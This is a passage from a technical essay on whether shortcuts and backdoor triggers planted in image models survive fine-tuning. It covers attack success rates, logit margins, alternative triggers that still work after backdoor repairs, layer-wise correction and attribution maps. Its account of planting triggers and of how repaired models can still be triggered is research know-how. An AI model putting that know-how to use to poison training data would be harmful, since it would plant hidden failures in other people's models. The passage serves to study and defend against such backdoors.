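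The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate relation. But a strong and general relation would probably have shown up in at least a few of them.

A correlation also differs from a patch experiment because it shows whether differences between source models carry over to the adapted models, not whether any bias survives. If all ten versions of CLIP had passed on the same moderate gender bias, the correlation could still have been close to zero. Similarly, the strength of the bias in the source model did not predict its downstream strength well in the yellow square experiment, where a higher planting rate made the source model more sensitive but had no clear effect on the downstream ASR.

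Ramos and colleagues report that the average similarity between the models' internal representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. They take this as evidence that adaptation makes the models converge, and conclude that it makes bias from pretraining largely irrelevant. That conclusion is too strong, because a high average can hide a difference that affects only certain images. Two source models that differ only in their response to a yellow square might look almost identical by this measure if the images used for the comparison contained no squares.

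### What a patch result predicts

A positive ASR difference is good evidence that a model can also inherit natural shortcuts. The cues in these experiments were very different from a yellow square, yet several affected models whose new training data did not contain them.

The direction of the effect is harder to predict because it depends on the new data. If the new data lack the cue, a patch experiment is a reasonable guide, and some of the source model's sensitivity should remain. If the new data contain the cue, its association with the new labels is probably a better guide than any patch result. Even a cue with no such association may behave differently from a patch, as happened with the balanced faces.

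A patch result provides very little information about the size of a natural shortcut's effect. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which the association between camera settings and subject was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Camera differences consistently interfered most with recognition when the association was strongest. An experimenter who tested only a patch that always appears with the label "dog" would not know where a natural cue falls on such a scale.

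The effect may also depend on which layers encode the cue. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut, and that the layers that contribute most to encoding it vary with the dataset and the network design. Freezing the same layers could therefore preserve most of the sensitivity to one cue but much less of the sensitivity to another.

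Natural shortcuts also occur together and can affect one another. Li built a dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object matched the type of car 95% of the time. Methods that made models rely less on one of these cues often made them rely more on the other. Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite with the invisible traces left by image processing: training that reduced sensitivity to JPEG compression also reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing. Measuring sensitivity to a single patch can't show whether reducing reliance on one shortcut will increase or reduce reliance on others.

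Researchers might still be able to estimate the size of a natural effect from a patch, but they would first have to establish how the two are related. They would need to plant a patch in a varied group of source models, adapt those models to several tasks, and measure the effects of the patch and a few natural cues in the same downstream models. If the models that kept more of the patch's effect also kept more of the natural cues' effects, a patch score could roughly predict the effects of similar cues.

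## What high and low scores leave undecided

A downstream model with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero may still respond to the patch, and one with a high ASR may respond to it quite differently from the source model.

### Changes too small to flip an answer

The ASR counts only answers that change. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a wren a raw class score, or *logit*, of 9 for "wren" and 4 for the runner-up. If the patch cuts that lead from 5 to 1, the answer is still "wren" and the ASR stays the same. If the patch cuts another picture's lead from 0.5 to −0.1, that picture counts as an error, although the patch affected it much less.

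*Datamodels* (2022), a study of how training images determine a network's outputs, calls this lead the *correct-class margin*. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, the lead and its mean change over $n$ test images are

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x), \qquad \Delta m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m(T(x_i)) - m(x_i)\big],$$

where $T$ adds the patch. The lead is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The experimenter calculates $\Delta m$ for both downstream models and subtracts, as with the ASR. If the patch lowers the average lead by 4 logits in the model with the patched source and by 0.5 in the control, planting accounts for 3.5 logits, even if both ASRs are 1%.

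This companion score uses information that a count of right and wrong answers discards. In *Datamodels*, more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by every model or incorrectly by every model, so correctness could not distinguish the models on those images.

Probabilities are less suitable than logits because they level off near 100%, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out. With two classes, if the correct class's logit lead falls from 5 to 1, its probability drops from 99.3% to 73.1%. A fall from 15 to 11 is just as large but leaves the probability above 99.99%.

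An average change in output can also show whether a patch raises or lowers a model's confidence in a class. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training by adding a feature to test images and averaging its effect over many models of each kind. One test added a yellow square 40 pixels wide to images shown to classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. The square raised average confidence in "landbird" by 12% in models trained from scratch, but lowered it by 4% in models pretrained on ImageNet. The models trained from scratch had apparently learned to associate yellow with land birds because some land birds in the training images were yellow. An untargeted ASR would not have shown that the effects had opposite signs.

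The companion score, $\Delta m$, is harder to compare between models because logits have no fixed scale. Doubling every logit leaves a model's answers and ASR unchanged but doubles $\Delta m$. Dividing $\Delta m$ by the model's average lead on unpatched images corrects for differences in scale. The uncorrected value is still worth publishing, because the average lead can also grow for reasons other than scale, as in the earlier example of the patched aeroplane. In that example, the scaled score would fall even though the response to the patch stayed the same.

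The mean change in the lead is most useful when the two ASRs are low or nearly equal, and when the new task is so easy that most leads are large. It adds little once the ASR is clearly above the control's. Someone who only wants to know how many errors the patch causes can ignore it, but a drop in the lead that doesn't show up in the ASR could matter if developers later use the model on harder pictures or adapt it again.

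Two opposing effects could also produce a small ASR difference. Unlike the clean source model, a source model trained with yellow squares on correctly labelled dogs has been trained to recognise objects beside a yellow square. Planting may therefore make the square less disruptive in general while also teaching the model to associate it with dogs. To separate these effects, the experimenter could train a third source model with the same number of squares spread evenly over all classes, so that the square doesn't predict the class.

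### When another pattern still works

A downstream model may stop responding to the planted patch and still keep part of what the source model learned, if some other pattern can produce the same internal change. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested this possibility in models that had learned a trigger directly. The researchers planted four kinds of trigger with false labels in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They measured the average change each trigger caused in a network's features. Then, for each test image, they searched for a different alteration that moved the features in the same direction and led to the same class. They call these alterations *alternative triggers*.

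They also tried the search on models that they had repaired with two published methods. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to attend to the same parts of an image as a clean model. These are the targeted ASRs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a model that ignored the trigger would score about 10%:

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
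|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The repairs nearly always appeared to work when tested with the original triggers, but the high scores of the alternative triggers suggest that much of the learned association remained.

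A search of this kind can often push even an untampered network towards a chosen class. The paper's clean-model check addresses only part of this problem. The original triggers scored at chance on clean models, but the researchers report no search for alternative triggers in those models. They acknowledge that a high ASR alone doesn't prove that an alteration uses the backdoor, so they also rely on the alteration's alignment with the measured feature change. But their search rewarded alignment, which makes that alignment weaker evidence than it may seem. On the unrepaired CIFAR-10 model with the white square, an ordinary search that didn't use the features did just as well (99.9% against 99.8%). Running both searches on clean models, with the same class and the same limit on the size of the alteration, would show how much of the effect depends on planting the backdoor.

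Other researchers have also revived backdoors that a repair had apparently removed. So it is quite plausible that an association can survive despite a low score, even if the scores in the table overstate how much survived.

Many studies of repairs measure success by the attack success rate (ASR) of a known trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for instance, reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished CLIP model and fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that contain it. The ASR fell below 10% for every type of attack, and accuracy on clean images changed by no more than about 1%. This is good evidence that the attackers' triggers had mostly stopped working, but other patterns might still have worked.

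The same doubt applies when the developer adds yellow squares evenly to the new data. Salman and colleagues found that this removed the square's effect under full fine-tuning, but the network may have learned to ignore only that square and still react to a yellow circle or an orange square. An experimenter can test a few such variants on both downstream models. Choosing the variants in advance, rather than searching for them, makes adversarial effects much less of a concern.

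### What the experiment cannot audit

Even a wide range of yellow shapes tests only one cue. A low score is no evidence about shortcuts that nobody planted, such as a watermark, a background or a camera setting. The model may have learned any of these from the same source images.

A tester can't use the experiment to audit a finished model whose training they didn't control, because they have no clean-source control to compare it with. They could still count the errors that a square causes, but couldn't tell how many come from a learned shortcut. The same is true of patches found by searching the model for ones that cause errors.

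A partial substitute is to train the finished model further on patched images and a copy of it on clean ones, then adapt both. This would measure how well the adaptation removes a recently learned shortcut from that network, but it would not reveal the shortcuts the network already had.

Explanation methods need only the finished model, so they might avoid this problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that idea on X-rays and dog photographs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to rely on none of these. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to the cue's class once the cue was added. For the normal models, that share had to stay below 10%.

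Some of the explanation methods could confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when the tester already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. When the tester didn't know the cue and could examine only ordinary images, none of the methods reliably distinguished the two groups of models. Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. For those who had been warned, the only helpful method was one that tests a model's response to a concept the user supplies, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

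Bacha and George show one way that an unknown cue can escape notice. Their network mistook a sheep for a cow because the red square was missing. Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, highlighted the sheep. The method can only highlight what is in the image, so it could not point to the missing square.

### What a high score leaves open

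Suppose an aircraft classifier has an ASR of 40% and its control has an ASR of 5%. Planting has evidently left some sensitivity, but the ASR doesn't show what form that sensitivity takes. The square was evidence of a dog in the source model. The aircraft classifier could have an ASR of 40% because the square still activates features for fur, or because it suppresses the features that detect wings.

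Comparing features could help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter could calculate the average change that the patch makes to the features, and the average difference between the features of dogs and those of other objects. If the two point in similar directions, and are much less aligned in the control, the downstream model probably still represents the square as something doglike. This test is most useful after full fine-tuning. With frozen features, the patch changes the features almost exactly as it did in the source model, so the only open question is how the new last layer uses that change.

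Similar directions don't prove that the feature change causes the errors. A more direct test is to add the change to the features of unpatched images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* did this for 100 CIFAR-10 images in a model with a planted white square. Adding 60% of the full change raised the average probability of the planted class from about 7% to about 90%, and adding all of it raised the probability to nearly 100%. The change was therefore enough to produce the planted answer without a patch. If the feature change also causes the aircraft classifier's errors, adding it to the features of unpatched aircraft images should produce many of the same wrong answers.

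An overall similarity score for two networks would be less useful. Shah and colleagues note that such scores are not always reliable for finding differences in how models behave.

### Which layer carries the effect

A high ASR also doesn't show where in the network the effect arises. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, come closest to testing this layer by layer. They planted triggers with false labels and measured the average feature change at five depths in the network, using 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. They then subtracted that change at one depth at a time and let the rest of the network finish the classification. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, these were the accuracies on images with the trigger:

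| Trigger | No correction | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Slight warping | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Different pattern for each image | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

All three models were 91% to 92% accurate on clean images, so the best correction nearly restored normal performance. The best depth for correction depended mostly on the trigger and was similar across datasets and network designs. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that correction works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a consistent change, because later layers discard image details that the network needs to recover the right answer.

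The experiment shows that a correction works in the first layer, but the network may store the association with the fixed patch elsewhere. The first layer responds to small areas of the image, so subtracting the average change the patch causes there is much like painting over the patch with an average background. That should work for almost any fixed patch, whether or not the model has learned to use it.

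An experimenter could look for the inherited part of the effect by measuring how much the features change at each depth in both downstream models, relative to their normal variation between images. The depth where the model with the patched source begins to respond more strongly than its control is a reasonable place to investigate. The inherited part may not be confined to one depth, since other research has found that shortcuts are usually spread over several layers.

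### What attribution maps can add

An attribution map scores each pixel by its importance to a model's answer. It might show whether the model is responding to the patch itself or mainly to the loss of useful information the patch covers. Planted triggers are a good test of these maps because the experimenter knows which pixels ought to matter.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used planted triggers to test nine attribution methods. They restored the pixels each method ranked highest to their original values and checked whether the trigger still worked. They also measured how many of the trigger's pixels each method had found. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than methods such as Grad-CAM, which enlarge a coarse map from inside the network. Making the trigger more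 visible didn't make it easier to locate, and the planting rate had little effect. A map that misses a bright yellow square is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it.

False alarms are as much of a problem. *Feature salience* (2026) describes dog classifiers trained with a watermark that predicted the class, with one that didn't, or with no watermark. The watermark stood out in the maps from all five methods tested, whichever data the model was trained on. Subtracting the map of the same picture without the watermark made the watermark stand out even more. Comparing patched and unpatched images within one model is therefore an inadequate control. The experimenter also needs maps from the clean-source control, and should look for importance that the patch gains only when the source was patched.

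The maps also depend on which class they explain. Adebayo and colleagues recommend the class associated with the cue, but an aircraft classifier has no such class if the cue is associated with dogs. The wrong class that the model assigns to the patched image is probably the best available choice. If the patch doesn't change the model's prediction, the second-ranked class is a reasonable alternative.

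Saliency maps may be especially useful when scores are low. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a test in which a watermark marked zebras for a classifier that distinguishes zebras from horses. When 25% of the images carried the watermark, it changed accuracy by only 3.6%, but its average importance rank in the maps was already about 2.3. At the highest watermark rate, accuracy changed by 50%, while the rank moved only to about 1.5. The maps showed most of the model's reliance on the watermark before it caused many errors.

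Other methods trace an answer back to the training images that influenced it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) added a small grid and false labels to 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, and its method found nearly all the planted images responsible for a triggered answer. Tracing an inherited effect would be harder because the patched images were used to train the source model, so a search limited to the downstream model's own training data would miss them.

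### Reading the scores together

These readings assume that the experimenter has repeated the training runs and that the differences are larger than chance would explain.

| Result | Reading it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR, low control | The downstream model inherited a sensitivity that came from planting | Test a patch of another colour, then compare the feature changes in both models |
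| High ASR, high control | The patch causes most of the errors by itself, which leaves little room for inheritance to show | Repeat with a smaller patch or one that covers less of the object |
| Low ASR, low control, strong response in the source model | Adaptation removed the sensitivity or left too little to change answers | Measure the mean change in the lead, then test variants of the patch |
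| Low ASR, low control, weak response in the source model | Planting failed, so the result is not evidence about inheritance | Use a larger patch or a higher planting rate and retrain the source model |
| Similar ASRs, but a larger fall in the lead with the patched source | Some sensitivity survived without changing many answers | Check the scale of the logits, then test harder images |
| ASR below the control's | Practice with the patch may have made it less disruptive | Add a source model trained with patches spread evenly over all classes |
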